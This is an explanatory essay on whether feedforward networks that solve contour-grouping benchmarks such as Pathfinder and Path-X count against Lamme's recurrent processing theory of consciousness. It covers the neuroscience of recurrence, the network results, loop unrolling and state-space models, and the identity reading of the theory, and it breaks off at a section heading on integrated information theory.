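# Does feedforward success at perceptual grouping count against the theory that consciousness is recurrent processing?

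## Recurrent processing theory, perceptual grouping, and the conflict between three claims

Recurrent processing theory is a theory of conscious vision that Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam, developed from about 2000 onwards. On this theory, a visual experience is, or arises from, activity that loops back through the visual areas of the brain, while activity that only runs forward from the eyes stays unconscious. The theory concerns what philosophers call phenomenal experience, such as what it is like to see a red square. This experience may be present even when a person cannot report or remember the square.

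Much of the evidence for recurrent processing theory comes from perceptual grouping, the sorting of the pieces of an image into contours, surfaces and objects. Brain signals that accompany grouping tend to come late, and in several experiments they disappear when the viewer fails to see the figure. Lamme attributes these signals to looping activity. Researchers have since built artificial networks that contain no loops and do well on some grouping tasks. If a system can group without loops, what do loops have to do with seeing? The answer depends on what the theory ties experience to, and the theory can be interpreted in more than one way on this point.

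### The feedforward sweep and recurrent processing

When light from a new image reaches the retina, signals travel to the primary visual cortex (V1) and then through a hierarchy of further visual areas. Neurons in V1 respond to simple features, such as the orientation of an edge, within one small patch of the image. Neurons higher up respond to whole shapes, and some of them to faces. Lamme and Roelfsema (2000), in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, called this first pass the feedforward sweep. In *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), Lamme estimated that the sweep takes about 10 milliseconds per level and reaches the whole brain within about 100 to 150 milliseconds. By then it has extracted colour, motion, depth and shape, and has prepared possible movements in response. On Lamme's account all of this is unconscious, so a face-selective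 neuron can fire without the person seeing a face.

Visual areas also have feedback connections, which run from higher areas to lower ones, and horizontal connections, which run between neurons in the same area. Recurrent processing is the exchange of signals over both. It begins among the lower visual areas within about 100 milliseconds of the image's appearance, so its start overlaps with the end of the sweep. It also changes responses that the sweep has already produced. For example, a V1 neuron at first responds to what is in its own small patch, then fires more or less strongly depending on what surrounds the patch.

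Lamme combines this distinction with another, between processing that stays shallow and processing that reaches deep into the brain. Together they give four stages, which the table lists, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness*.

| | Feedforward | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Stage 1: signals pass forward locally, within the visual system | Stage 3: signals travel back to earlier visual areas and set up local loops |
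| Deep | Stage 2: signals reach areas where they can influence action | Stage 4: loops extend across widespread areas of the brain |

Lamme holds that experience begins at stage 3, when signals start to loop within the visual areas. At stage 2 the signals have travelled further, far enough to guide a movement, but he thinks the person still sees nothing because the signals have not begun to loop. The global neuronal workspace theory, a prominent rival, requires stage 4 because it ties consciousness to information that many brain systems can use at once. The two theories therefore disagree about a person whose visual processing stops at stage 3. Lamme holds that she has an experience she is unable to report.

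### Grouping a contour and a textured figure

Brooks, in a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Perceptual Organization*, defines perceptual grouping as the process of determining which regions and parts of a scene belong together in larger units, such as objects or patterns. Contours are a simple example. Suppose a screen shows a hundred short dashes scattered at all angles, and a dozen of them happen to lie end to end along a gentle bend. A viewer sees a curve, even though the dashes in it are individually no different from those around them, because of the way they line up. The Gestalt psychologists of the early 20th century, who first catalogued such effects, called this principle good continuation.

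Lamme has spent much of his career on another case, the perception of surfaces. Short line segments cover an entire image, leaning one way inside a central square and the other way outside it. The square has no outline and is no brighter than the rest, yet viewers see a textured square on top of a background that seems to continue behind it. To see the image this way, the visual system has to join similar segments into surfaces and treat one surface as the figure and the other as the ground, which vision scientists call figure-ground segregation. A V1 neuron whose patch lies well inside the square receives a few parallel segments. It would receive the same segments if that texture filled the entire image, so whatever distinguishes figure from ground has to come from outside the patch.

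Some grouping is much easier than this. Roelfsema and Houtkamp (2011), in *Incremental grouping of image elements in vision*, distinguish two processes. The first, base grouping, relies on neurons tuned to combinations of features. For example, many neurons respond to edges of one particular orientation that move in one particular direction. When such a neuron fires, it signals the orientation and motion together. Because the wiring determines in advance which features combine, one forward pass is enough to group them.

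But base grouping needs a detector for every combination, and no brain could have enough detectors for long curves, because the number of possible shapes grows exponentially with the length of the curve. Incremental grouping handles such cases by linking the neurons that respond to neighbouring elements, then the neighbours of those, so that the group grows along the object step by step. This takes a measurable amount of time. When people judge whether two coloured circles lie on the same curve, their reaction times rise linearly with the length of the curve between the circles. *Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans* presents this as a typical case of serial grouping.

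Lamme draws the line between unconscious and conscious vision in nearly the same place. His *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (2020) counts base grouping among the hardwired operations that continue under anaesthesia, or when a second image quickly follows the first and hides it from awareness. The organisation of distant elements into figure and ground does not survive these conditions. But Roelfsema and Houtkamp hold that attention to objects plays a role in grouping, while Lamme holds that the brain completes figure-ground segregation even when the viewer attends to something else. So tracing a long curve and seeing a textured square may be different operations, and a system that can do one may be unable to do the other.

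### The Pathfinder task

Pathfinder is a common test of contour grouping in artificial networks. Linsley, Kim and colleagues adapted it from a psychological experiment in *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (2018). The task is to tell whether a dashed curve joins two white circles. Each 150-by-150-pixel image contains two long dashed curves and several shorter ones as distractors. The circles sit at the two ends of the same long curve in positive images, and at one end of each long curve in negative images. Linsley and colleagues made three versions, with long curves of 6, 9 and 14 dashes and distractors a third as long. Each version has a million different images, 900,000 for training and the rest for testing.

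The design removes the easy cues. Positive and negative images have the same ingredients, and the area around a circle looks much the same in both, with a dashed curve leading away from the circle. A system that only inspected these areas would perform at chance. To do better, it must somehow take account of which dashes belong to which curve, across much of the image and through the clutter. It does not have to show this grouping, because the test requires only a yes or no answer.

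The networks tested are either feedforward or recurrent. In a feedforward network, each layer passes its results only to later layers, so the units form no loops and a single pass turns the image into an answer. In a recurrent network, at least one unit's output returns to influence that unit at a later moment, so the network can keep processing one image over several time steps. Linsley and colleagues built a recurrent network with horizontal connections modeled on those in the visual cortex. It needed at least 4 time steps for curves of 6 dashes, 6 for curves of 9 and 8 for curves of 14, much as people need longer for longer curves. The feedforward networks of 2018 did poorly as the curves got longer, but some later ones do well.

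### Three claims that cannot all be true

Whether a successful feedforward network matters to a theory of consciousness depends partly on what a mental state is. According to the identity theory, a mental state is identical to a certain physical state, in the way that water is H₂O. Functionalists hold instead that something is a mental state because of its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes in behaviour and in other mental states. They usually add that quite different physical systems can fill the same role (multiple realisation), as a pendulum and a quartz crystal can both keep time in a clock.

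With these ideas in hand, the problem comes down to three claims.

- (T) A system has visual experience if and only if it has recurrent processing.
- (F) A system has visual experience if and only if it organises the scene by grouping.
- (O) Some system groups without recurrent processing.

T simplifies Lamme's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory as the claim that a type of recurrent processing in sensory areas is necessary and sufficient for perceptual consciousness, and adds that this is what it is for a visual state to be conscious. Lamme has even suggested defining consciousness as recurrent processing. T doesn't limit the claim to one type of recurrent processing or to sensory areas. It also doesn't mention neurons, so recurrent processing in silicon would count too.

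F also comes from Lamme's work. In *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, he looks for visual functions that are necessary and sufficient for a conscious percept, and his candidate is perceptual organisation. He cautions that experiments mostly establish correlations and seldom show that a function is necessary and sufficient. F omits that caveat and is a deliberately strong version of the view that recurrence matters because of what it achieves. A milder version might require both grouping and something further, such as the integration of colour, shape and depth into one percept. "Grouping" in F also has to mean more than base grouping, which, according to Lamme, happens unconsciously all the time.

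O requires only a single example. A feedforward network that passes Pathfinder would be one, provided it really does group the dashes and have no recurrence.

Any two of the claims can be true together. T and F are both true if everything that groups uses loops, which makes O false. Experience, recurrence and grouping then always occur together, and as long as brains were the only systems that grouped well, nobody had to ask whether experience goes with recurrence or with grouping. T and O are both true if the feedforward network groups the dashes but has no visual experience, which makes F false. F and O are both true if the network groups the dashes and therefore has a visual experience without any loops, which makes T false.

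The three claims cannot all be true. According to O, there is a system that groups and has no recurrent processing. F implies that this system has visual experience because it groups, while T implies that it has none because it lacks recurrent processing.

This derivation uses only T's claim that experience requires recurrence and F's claim that grouping is enough for experience. The feedforward network's success at grouping is therefore compatible with the view that recurrence is enough for experience but other things might be too, and with the view that experience requires much more than grouping. T, read literally, also implies that every loop in every electronic circuit brings experience with it. That is a familiar reason to doubt T, but revising T to avoid this implication would not remove the contradiction.

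The three claims can't all be true, and positions in the debate differ over which to give up. On the identity reading of the theory, experience is recurrent activity itself, whatever tasks the system can do. Its supporters keep T, can accept O, and give up F. On the function reading, recurrence matters because of what it achieves, above all an organised percept. Its supporters keep F, and if a feedforward network does group, they give up T, because loops are then the brain's method of grouping and other systems may have other methods. Critics who object that T makes recurrence idle, or that no experiment could test T, also want to give it up, but they need not accept F. One can also keep T and F and reject O, by arguing either that the network gets the right answers on Pathfinder without grouping anything or that it contains recurrence in some less obvious form.

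## What feedforward networks have achieved on grouping tasks, and whether they are free of recurrence

A network establishes claim O only if it really groups and lacks recurrence in whatever sense matters to Lamme's theory. Test scores are evidence only about whether it groups. Its diagram is a poor guide to whether it lacks recurrence, because a network drawn without loops may still repeat one operation many times or run on a chip full of loops.

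Success at grouping also comes in grades. The lowest is high accuracy on one benchmark, a standard set of test images. A network can reach it with a method that has little in common with human vision and fails on other kinds of images. A higher grade is human-like performance across several tasks, with errors on the images that people get wrong and extra processing where people need extra time. The highest is an identical input-output function, which means that two systems give the same output for every possible input. Experiments cannot establish this because nobody can test every image, but we can sometimes prove it from how the two systems are built.

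### Deep convolutional networks on Pathfinder

Most of the feedforward networks that researchers first tried on Pathfinder were convolutional. Each layer of a convolutional network slides small filters, called kernels, across the previous layer's output, starting with the image in the first layer. A unit in the first layer receives input from a small patch of pixels. Units in later layers receive input from wider regions, but a shallow network may have too few layers for any unit to receive input from both white circles.

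Linsley and colleagues built fifteen such networks with one, three or five layers. They varied the width of the kernels and gave some networks extra operations for gathering context. The one-layer networks did best on curves of 6 dashes and performed no better than chance on longer ones. Most of the three-layer networks coped with 9 dashes but gained little on 14. Of the five-layer networks, only the one with the widest kernels came close to solving the 14-dash version, and it learned slowly.

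Much deeper networks did better. The team trained three residual networks (ResNets), in which each block of layers adds its result to the signal it received, making very deep networks easier to train. The 152-layer version solved the whole challenge, but the 18-layer and 50-layer versions did not. A fully convolutional network, a U-Net and a SegNet, all designed to label every pixel of an image, also solved it. The paper that introduced Pathfinder therefore also reported the first feedforward networks to solve it.

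These feedforward networks needed far more parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) than the recurrent network in that paper, which had a single recurrent layer. The fully convolutional network needed about 200 times as many, the U-Net over 350 times as many, and the 152-layer ResNet nearly 1,000 times as many. Linsley and colleagues regard this as a brute-force solution, and it's a good reason for a brain with limited space to use loops, but O isn't about how many parameters a network needs.

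### Overlapping letters and small training sets

A year later, much of the same team added a second task, the cluttered ABC challenge, in *Disentangling Neural Mechanisms for Perceptual Grouping* (Kim, Linsley and colleagues, 2019). Each image shows two distorted letters, which often overlap, and two white markers. The network has to tell whether both markers lie on the same letter. Good continuation helps little, because strokes from different letters can run into each other, but knowing what letters look like helps a good deal.

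They also cut the data for each version of Pathfinder from the earlier million images to 60,000, used 45,000 for the letters, and again held back a tenth for evaluation. They chose the smallest sets on which every network passed 90% accuracy at the easy level, and kept the same sizes for the more varied images.

The agreement figures in the table come from a web experiment with 648 people, who had about a second to judge each image. Kim and colleagues correlated each network's confidence on the hard images with people's accuracy on the same images, then divided the result by an upper estimate of how well two groups of people agree. They made this comparison only for networks that had solved the task.

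| Network | Pathfinder | Letters | Agreement with people: Pathfinder | Agreement with people: letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, horizontal and top-down connections | Solved | Solved | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| Recurrent, horizontal only | Solved | Struggled | 0.721 | |
| Recurrent, top-down only | Struggled as curves grew | Solved | | 0.538 |
| Same network without either | Struggled | Struggled | | |
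| ResNet-152 | Solved | Failed | 0.426 | |
| ResNet-50 | Solved | Failed | 0.234 | |
| ResNet-18 | Struggled as curves grew | Solved | | 0.249 |
| U-Net | Struggled as curves grew | Solved | | 0.324 |

The deep feedforward networks solved the curves and failed on the letters, while the shallower ResNet and the U-Net did the opposite. No network learned both tasks from the small training sets. When Kim and colleagues kept the letters apart or drew them in different shades, no network had any special trouble, so the clutter caused the difficulty.

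Kim and colleagues concluded that purely feedforward networks have a clear limitation on cluttered scenes, but their further tests suggest a narrower one. With four times as many letter images, ResNet-50 solved the letters too, so a single feedforward design can learn both tasks given enough examples. ResNet-152 still failed. Similarly, the U-Net solved long curves in 2018 with about sixteen times the training data it had in 2019, when it struggled with them. The extra data probably explains the difference, though the training procedures also differed between the two papers. Kim and colleagues say they were measuring how efficiently networks learn from examples. A network that needs more examples to learn to group still groups, so it would support O just as well.

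### Transformers and state-space models

Most of the recent Pathfinder scores come from a different version of the task. Long Range Arena, a benchmark for long-sequence models that Tay and colleagues published in 2020, presents each image as a single line of pixels, with the rows joined end to end. Images have 1,024 pixels in its standard Pathfinder task and 16,384 in a longer version called Path-X. Vertically adjacent pixels end up a full row apart, so a model has to learn the two-dimensional layout as well as trace the curve.

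Transformers, the networks behind current language models, at first did badly on this. In each layer of a Transformer, an operation called attention gives every position information from other positions, weighted by what the positions contain. When a Transformer classifies an image, the signal passes once through a fixed number of layers, so the network is feedforward.

Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) showed in *Never Train from Scratch* that the poor scores were due in large part to the training method. They hid half the pixels in every image and first trained each network to fill them in, using only the task's own images. They then trained it to judge whether the circles lie on one curve. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where chance is 50%.

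| Model | Preliminary training | Pathfinder | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original size | No | 71.40 | Chance |
| Transformer, original size | Yes | 88.45 | 87.73 |
| Larger Transformer, newer position code | No | 76.64 | 84.72 |
| Larger Transformer, newer position code | Yes | 94.16 | 92.98 |
| S4 | No | 94.20 | 96.35 |
| S4 | Yes | 94.92 | 96.94 |

S4 is a state-space model, a type of network that carries a running summary along the sequence. The first two rows are for the same network, which went from chance to 88% on Path-X with no change to its design.

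The results of Amos and colleagues, including the 84.72% they obtained without pretraining, contradict the claim in Hioki's *Complex-valued Phase-Coherent Transformers* (2026) that every Transformer with standard attention scores at chance on Path-X. Hioki's own model, which combines attention with a linear recurrence, reaches 92.71%. The best result Hioki lists is 98.58%, from a state-space model called S5.

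On the short version, scores for Transformers and related models still vary widely. *FLARE* (2025) reports 70.52% for ordinary attention, 53.83% for a faster variant and 71.91% for its own design, while *Converting Transformers into DGNNs Form* (2025) reports 88.43% for a model derived from the Transformer. Some of this variation is unrelated to grouping. The image is flattened into a line of pixels, which creates a difficulty that eyes don't face. *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking* (2026) points out that standard Transformers do poorly when each pixel's position is encoded only as its place in that line, and that separate codes for row and column suit the task better.

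*FLARE++* (2026), citing work by Miralles-González and colleagues, notes that the Long Range Arena tasks contain biases of locality and position, so a high score may partly reflect how well a model's built-in assumptions fit these images. Memorising is less of a worry, because the network is scored on images it has not trained on. This matters because in one of Hioki's experiments, a version of the model with a narrower range of settings got 99.9% of its training images right but 53% of new ones.

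Feedforward networks of more than one architecture have therefore reached the lowest grade of success. Convolutional networks solved the original Pathfinder images, and Transformers score about 93% on a version that hides the layout of the image.

### Whether the successful networks err as people do

A network can be accurate without grouping as people do, or without grouping at all, since it may reach its answers by some statistical route that never assigns dashes to curves. One way to investigate is to compare its errors with people's. In Kim and colleagues' data, ResNet-152 and the recurrent network with horizontal connections both solved the hard curves, but they had difficulty with different images, and the recurrent network's pattern of difficulty correlated much more strongly with people's (0.721 against 0.426). The gap persisted after Kim and colleagues controlled for differences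 in accuracy (partial correlations of 0.487 and 0.290). On the letters, the recurrent networks also matched people more closely than the feedforward ones did.

Timing is harder to compare. People and the 2018 recurrent network both take longer on longer curves, but ResNet-152 runs every image through all 152 layers before it answers, whatever the curve's length. A researcher could still measure at which layer the answer becomes available.

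Newer vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image, do well on another grouping task. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) asked people whether two dots lay on the same object, and they were right 90% of the time. The best network, DINOv3, scored 91.9%. A vision transformer that learned from labelled pictures in a smaller dataset scored only 70.6%, so the architecture alone is not enough. People were slower when the dots lay near an object's edge, on a narrow part, or on parts with different textures. A network can match people's average accuracy without having trouble in the same places, so researchers also need to compare judgments of individual images. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), for example, uses ten people's trial-by-trial responses to silhouettes, so it can check whether a model and a person err on the same pictures.

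The evidence on Gestalt principles is mixed. Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, cite studies in which vision models recognised dashed curves by continuity, but the results on grouping by proximity conflict, and researchers still dispute how far the models complete unfinished shapes. The result for figure-ground segregation is clearer. Vision models tend to treat the region that bulges outward as the figure, as people do, and Arnold and Gröbner looked for the internal computations that govern this choice in a vision transformer called BEiT. In Lamme's textured square, however, the viewer has only the slant of the line segments to go on, so a preference for convex figures does not show that a network can separate two textures.

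The skill can be fragile in large general-purpose models. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Each model had to follow a wire from its port and list the coloured dots along it. The wires never crossed or overlapped. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave the full list correctly in 76.7% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 51.8%. A common error was to start on the right wire and jump to the one next to it.

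They then used a single spiral and wound it more and more tightly. People stayed near 99%, while GPT-5.4 fell from 94.7% to 20.3% and Gemini 3 Flash from 96.0% to 48.3%. *TraversalBench* (2026) also describes path following as surprisingly brittle in such models. Later models may do better, and these are not pure tests of feedforward vision, because a vision-language model writes its answer piece by piece and uses each piece as input for the next.

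One of the follow-up tests in Hong and colleagues isolates the forward part by examining the vision encoder of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes the image before the model produces any words. A simple classifier, reading the encoder's activity at one dot, could always identify that dot's colour. Its accuracy for the colour of the next dot on the path fell from 57.0% to 36.6% when the researchers added two nearby paths. The encoder still represented the local feature, but represented what it belonged to less reliably, which resembles the division between base and incremental grouping. But nobody had trained this encoder specifically on path tracing, so its failure doesn't count against networks that had such training.

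Feedforward networks have not been shown to reach the middle grade of success. Some match people's accuracy on particular tasks, but in the most direct comparison of errors, recurrent networks made errors more like people's.

### Unrolling a loop into layers

The highest grade is the easiest to reach, because engineers can reach it by construction. For example, a strip of five cells might be filled 1 1 1 0 1, where 1 means filled and 0 means empty. The task is to label the filled cells that are connected to cell 1. Cell 1 gets the label at the start if it is filled. At each update, a cell has the label if it is filled and either it or a neighbour had the label just before.

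In this very small case of incremental grouping, the labels begin as 1 0 0 0 0. They are 1 1 0 0 0 after one update and 1 1 1 0 0 after two, and then they stop changing. Cell 4 is empty, so the label never reaches cell 5, even though cell 5 is filled.

One way to build this is with five units, one per cell, that exchange signals with their neighbours and update four times. Another is with four layers of five units. The first layer uses the starting labels to compute the values the loop would hold after one update, the second layer computes the values after two, and so on. Every layer also receives input showing which cells are filled. The second design is an unrolled network, and no signal in it returns to a unit it has already passed through. The two designs agree after every step, so they give the same final output for all 32 ways of filling the strip. Four steps are always enough because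 cell 5 is four steps from cell 1.

The loop handles a longer strip by running more updates, while the unrolled network needs more layers. With 100 cells, the loop needs 100 units and 99 updates, and the unrolled network needs 99 layers of 100 units, or 9,900 units. If the unrolled network keeps only its four original layers and they are widened, the label stops at cell 5 however far the filled cells continue.

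The same construction works for the recurrent network that Linsley and colleagues built. That network handled the longest curves in eight time steps, so eight copies of its recurrent layer, each feeding the next and receiving the original image signal, would give the same answer as the recurrent network on every Pathfinder image. This requires no training or testing. But the feedforward copy is matched to another network, and no one has shown that any network has the same input-output function as a human visual system.

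### Does the unrolled network still repeat itself?

The unrolled four-layer strip network has no loops among its units, so it has no physical recurrence if it is built as the diagram shows. But each layer applies the same rule to the previous layer's output. The network therefore has algorithmic recurrence, which is the repeated application of one operation to its own output, regardless of the physical implementation. Someone who thinks Lamme's theory is about algorithmic recurrence can therefore deny that the network is an example of O.

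That reply works because the four layers have tied weights, meaning they share the same connection strengths. In most feedforward networks, each layer has its own weights. Suppose the first layer of the strip network determines only whether cell 2 gets the label and copies everything else. The second layer does this for cell 3, the third for cell 4 and the fourth for cell 5. The final output is the same as before for all 32 fillings. The network still repeats an operation if we describe each layer as moving the label along by one cell, but not if we describe what the individual units do, since that differs from layer to layer. Whether untied weights remove the algorithmic recurrence therefore depends on how coarsely we describe the operation, which the definition doesn't specify.

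Another design avoids the problem by using a single layer of five units. The label reaches a cell only if that cell and all the cells before it are filled, so unit 1 can check cell 1, unit 2 can check cells 1 and 2, and so on up to unit 5, which checks all five. This design gives the same output as the earlier ones for every filling, but no label spreads from cell to cell and no operation works on its own output.

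| Design for the five-cell strip | Units | Loops among the units | One operation repeated on its own output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, four updates | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Unrolled, tied weights | 20 | No | Yes |
| Unrolled, untied weights | 20 | No | Depends on the description |
| One layer | 5 | No | No |

The one-layer design works because a strip has only one route from cell 1 to any other cell. A two-dimensional image has many possible routes, and a network that checked each one separately would run short of detectors, which is also why base grouping is useless for long curves. Very deep networks may find an intermediate solution.

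This is why the success of ResNet-152 leaves part of O unsettled. Its layers have separate weights, and it may have learned either to spread a label along the curve, a little further with each block, or to use some shortcut that happens to work on Pathfinder. A critic can say that the first method groups the dashes by a kind of recurrence, and can doubt that the second, which has no recurrence, groups them at all. Researchers can't tell from the network's accuracy which method it uses. They would have to look inside, as Kim and colleagues did with their recurrent network, where they could watch activity pick out the target curve segment by segment while the clutter faded.

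There is a similar doubt about whether the U-Net is free of recurrence. Its signal passes from fine to coarse layers and then back up to fine ones, with direct links between layers of the same scale. The later fine layers are separate from the earlier ones, so the signal never loops. Kim and colleagues nevertheless describe the network as effectively equivalent to one that runs top-down feedback for one time step.

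### One model, computed in two ways

State-space models bring out the same issue with a real system that scores over 96% on Path-X. Amos and colleagues set out the basic form. The model reads the pixels one at a time. At pixel n it takes in the value uₙ, updates an internal state xₙ and produces an output yₙ:

xₙ = A xₙ₋₁ + B uₙ

yₙ = C xₙ

A, B and C are fixed after training. Written this way, the model is recurrent, because each state depends on the one before. But each step only multiplies and adds, so we can substitute the first equation into itself repeatedly until the earlier states drop out. This leaves a weighted sum of the inputs, in which the input from k steps back has the weight C Aᵏ B. That sum is a convolution, and a computer can compute the outputs for all the pixels at once without storing any state.

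Suppose A = ½, B = C = 1, and the inputs are 1, 0, 2. The recurrence takes the state from 1 to 0.5 and then to 2.25 (half of 0.5, plus 2). The convolution has weights 1, ½ and ¼, so its third output is 2 × 1 + 0 × ½ + 1 × ¼, which is also 2.25.

Both methods are used in practice, and Hioki computes the recurrence in the Path-X model by a fast form of convolution. The two methods use the same trained numbers and give the same answers, apart from rounding, so whether S4 is recurrent depends on the definition. If recurrence means something a system does while it runs, S4 has algorithmic recurrence when a computer steps through the pixels but not when it takes the weighted sums. If it's enough that some recurrence describes the input-output function, S4 always has it, but so does the one-layer strip network, and hardly anything would count as feedforward. The first definition is more useful,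 but it has the odd consequence that a programmer could add or remove what T treats as a condition for experience by switching between two ways of doing the same calculation.

Another reason not to rely on S4 in this debate is that its recurrence runs along the line of pixels, whereas the recurrence in Lamme's theory changes responses that neurons have already given. A basic state-space layer that reads the pixels in one direction never revises its output for an earlier pixel, even when a computer runs it as a loop.

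### Networks and the chips that run them

All the networks in these experiments were programs, which complicates the idea of physical recurrence. Suppose a laboratory runs ResNet-152 and a recurrent network on the same graphics processor. To compute one layer of the ResNet, the processor reads numbers from memory, multiplies and adds them, and writes the results back. It then reads those results and uses the same circuits to compute the next layer. It runs the recurrent network the same way, except that it reads the same weights each time. Signals therefore cycle between memory and the arithmetic circuits in both cases, even though only the recurrent network's diagram contains a loop.

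Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, explains why this matters. Butlin and colleagues (2023) list recurrent processing theory among the theories on which the right computation could be enough for consciousness, provided that the recurrence it requires is understood as algorithmic. On the other reading, the theory requires a particular causal arrangement of physical parts. Albantakis defends integrated information theory, which fits the second reading because it ties consciousness to the way a system's parts constrain one another. She cites Findlay and colleagues (2024), who analysed a simple model of a computer simulating a small network and found that the computer's causal structure was very different from the network's. On this view, we can learn little about a machine's causal structure from a diagram of the program it runs.

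If T concerns physical recurrence, no benchmark result so far gives a clean example of O, because the feedforward solvers ran on looping hardware. A defender of T would have to say whether loops between memory and processor are the right kind. These loops carry the intermediate results of any program, including one that sorts a list of names, so it's hard to see why they should matter to vision. A laboratory could also remove the problem by giving every layer its own circuits. For the five-cell strip, this would take a handful of ordinary logic gates wired in one direction, with no loops of either sort between gates. For a 152-layer ResNet, it would be a large and wasteful project, but possible in principle.

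## The view that the theory concerns activity, not ability

Supporters of the identity reading can accept that ResNet-152 groups the dashes in a Pathfinder image and still deny that it sees a curve, because they tie experience to recurrent processing (T), not to grouping (F). The best case for this position is Lamme's 2006 argument that researchers should judge what people experience partly from their brain activity, not only from what they say and do.

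### Why Lamme does not rely on reports alone

Lamme begins with split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Such a patient can name an object that appears on her right. When the object appears on her left, she says she sees nothing, but she can often draw it or pick it out from a row of objects with her left hand. The right half of the brain receives the image and controls that hand, but it can't produce speech. Her drawing therefore suggests that she saw the object, despite what she says. The experiment can't settle whether she did, because she may have the experience and lack only the language to report it.

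Reports also depend on attention and memory. In one experiment that Lamme describes, people watched a stream of letters in the middle of a screen and reported the white vowels. Squares that differed from the background only in texture sometimes appeared around the letters. Half the participants said at the end of the experiment that they had seen no squares, although recordings showed recurrent interactions among their visual areas. Asking them only then can't establish whether they never saw the squares or saw them and immediately forgot them.

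Even a yes-or-no report involves a decision. Supèr and colleagues recorded from V1 in monkeys that reported whether a textured figure was present, and found that they reported a figure only when recurrent signals occurred. When the experimenters added more trials without a figure, the monkeys became more cautious, and recurrent signals then also occurred on trials where they failed to report a figure. The extra trials may have changed only how willing the monkeys were to respond.

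Researchers also disagree about which behaviour counts as evidence of experience. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to V1, can point at things they say they can't see, and researchers treat this pointing as unconscious. People with neglect fail to look at or handle objects on one side, and researchers take this failure as a sign that the objects do not reach consciousness. Researchers therefore treat the same kind of behaviour as unconscious in blindsight but as a mark of consciousness in neglect.

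Lamme's remedy is to give neural and behavioural measures equal weight. He accepts reports where there is little reason to doubt them, as when someone describes a clearly visible object or a blindsight patient denies seeing an object. He then looks for the brain activity that distinguishes clear cases of seeing from clear cases of not seeing, and uses it to judge the doubtful ones, such as the unreported squares. The philosopher Ned Block described much the same method in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007).

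### Why recurrence remains

When people see something and can report it, signals loop among visual areas and between those areas and parts of the frontal and parietal lobes. Experience might depend on the neurons' activity, the involvement of the frontal and parietal areas, or the loops.

Lamme rules out the first two with masking experiments, in which a second image hides the first from awareness. The hidden image still briefly activates neurons throughout the brain, including object-selective neurons and neurons in the frontal lobes. So activity is not enough for experience, even when it reaches frontal areas. Masking does disrupt the later signals, which probably come from feedback.

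A more recent result fits this argument. Bellet and colleagues found that activity in the prefrontal cortex showed what a subject was viewing as early as 50 milliseconds after the image appeared. Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, attributes this early activity to a feedforward wave that is almost certainly unconscious. His interpretation is reasonable, but it assumes that a forward pass produces no experience, so the result is not independent evidence for that assumption.

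Lamme also argues from learning. Connections between neurons tend to strengthen when the neurons they join are active at the same time. Recurrent processing creates this condition, so he expects it to leave lasting changes in the brain, while a forward pass alone leaves none. He sees no reason why frontal neurons should make a special difference, since they fire in the same way as visual ones.

Lamme argues by elimination, but he mentions one possibility that he hasn't ruled out. Experience may depend on high-level neurons firing for longer, and recurrent processing may merely be how the brain prolongs that firing. How long face-selective neurons fire correlates strongly with how visible a masked face is. Lamme suggests interrupting feedback to V1 with magnetic pulses while recording from these neurons. If people still saw the face when the firing continued without feedback, T would be false.

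With this question still open, Lamme wrote, "We could even define consciousness as recurrent processing". He compared this to classifying dolphins as mammals and sodium as a metal, where scientists had good reasons to go against appearances. On this definition, the people who denied seeing the squares could still have experienced them, provided the recurrent interactions were strong enough. But Lamme did not claim that the definition "is ultimately correct", and said he was advocating the approach.

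T is therefore a firmer claim than the one Lamme made in 2006, and he may no longer favour the identity reading. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), which Lamme co-authored, includes a table prepared by the theories' proponents. The table classifies recurrent processing theory as a form of functionalism whose functions "happen to be mediated by recurrent interactions in most brains". This fits Lamme's later emphasis on perceptual organisation. Support for the identity reading therefore has to come from the 2006 arguments rather than from Lamme's authority.

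### The verdict on a feedforward solver

If experience is recurrent activity, a feedforward solver that really lacks recurrence has no experience, however well it performs. It would get its answers by unconscious processing, much as the feedforward sweep in a human brain can categorise a face without the person consciously seeing it.

The solver's success does contradict the separate claim that grouping requires recurrence. O is the denial of that claim. T is not about what grouping requires, so a supporter of T can give the claim up. The supporter can even keep the narrower claim that human brains need recurrence to group, because a network with 152 layers does not show how a brain with far fewer stages could group without it.

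Electric lighting offers a parallel. When every electric bulb had a white-hot filament, someone might have thought that a bulb had to be very hot inside to light a room. LED bulbs refuted that belief but left intact the theory that heat is the motion of molecules, because that theory is not about what it takes to light a room.

Lamme's argument supports this reply. His inference from masking to recurrence assumes that people fail to see masked images and that masking disrupts later signals while sparing the forward pass. It doesn't assume that grouping requires recurrence, although the 2006 paper says that recurrent processing helps with grouping. A machine that groups without recurrence is therefore consistent with both assumptions.

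The comparison with the feedforward sweep is weak because the sweep recognises faces but, on Lamme's account, does not organise distant elements into figure and ground. If a feedforward solver does this, it does unconsciously something that Lamme thinks people only do consciously. His supporters therefore have to add it to the list of things unconscious processing can do.

Defenders of the theory can point out that the list of abilities thought not to require experience has grown before. Lamme cites experiments in which people recognised objects, processed the meaning of words and even reasoned without being able to report what they had processed. Those experiments weaken any general inference from a sophisticated ability to experience. They make it less surprising that the feedforward solver would lack experience, but they don't establish that it does, because they don't show that grouping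 can occur without experience.

### Integrated information theory and its toy systems

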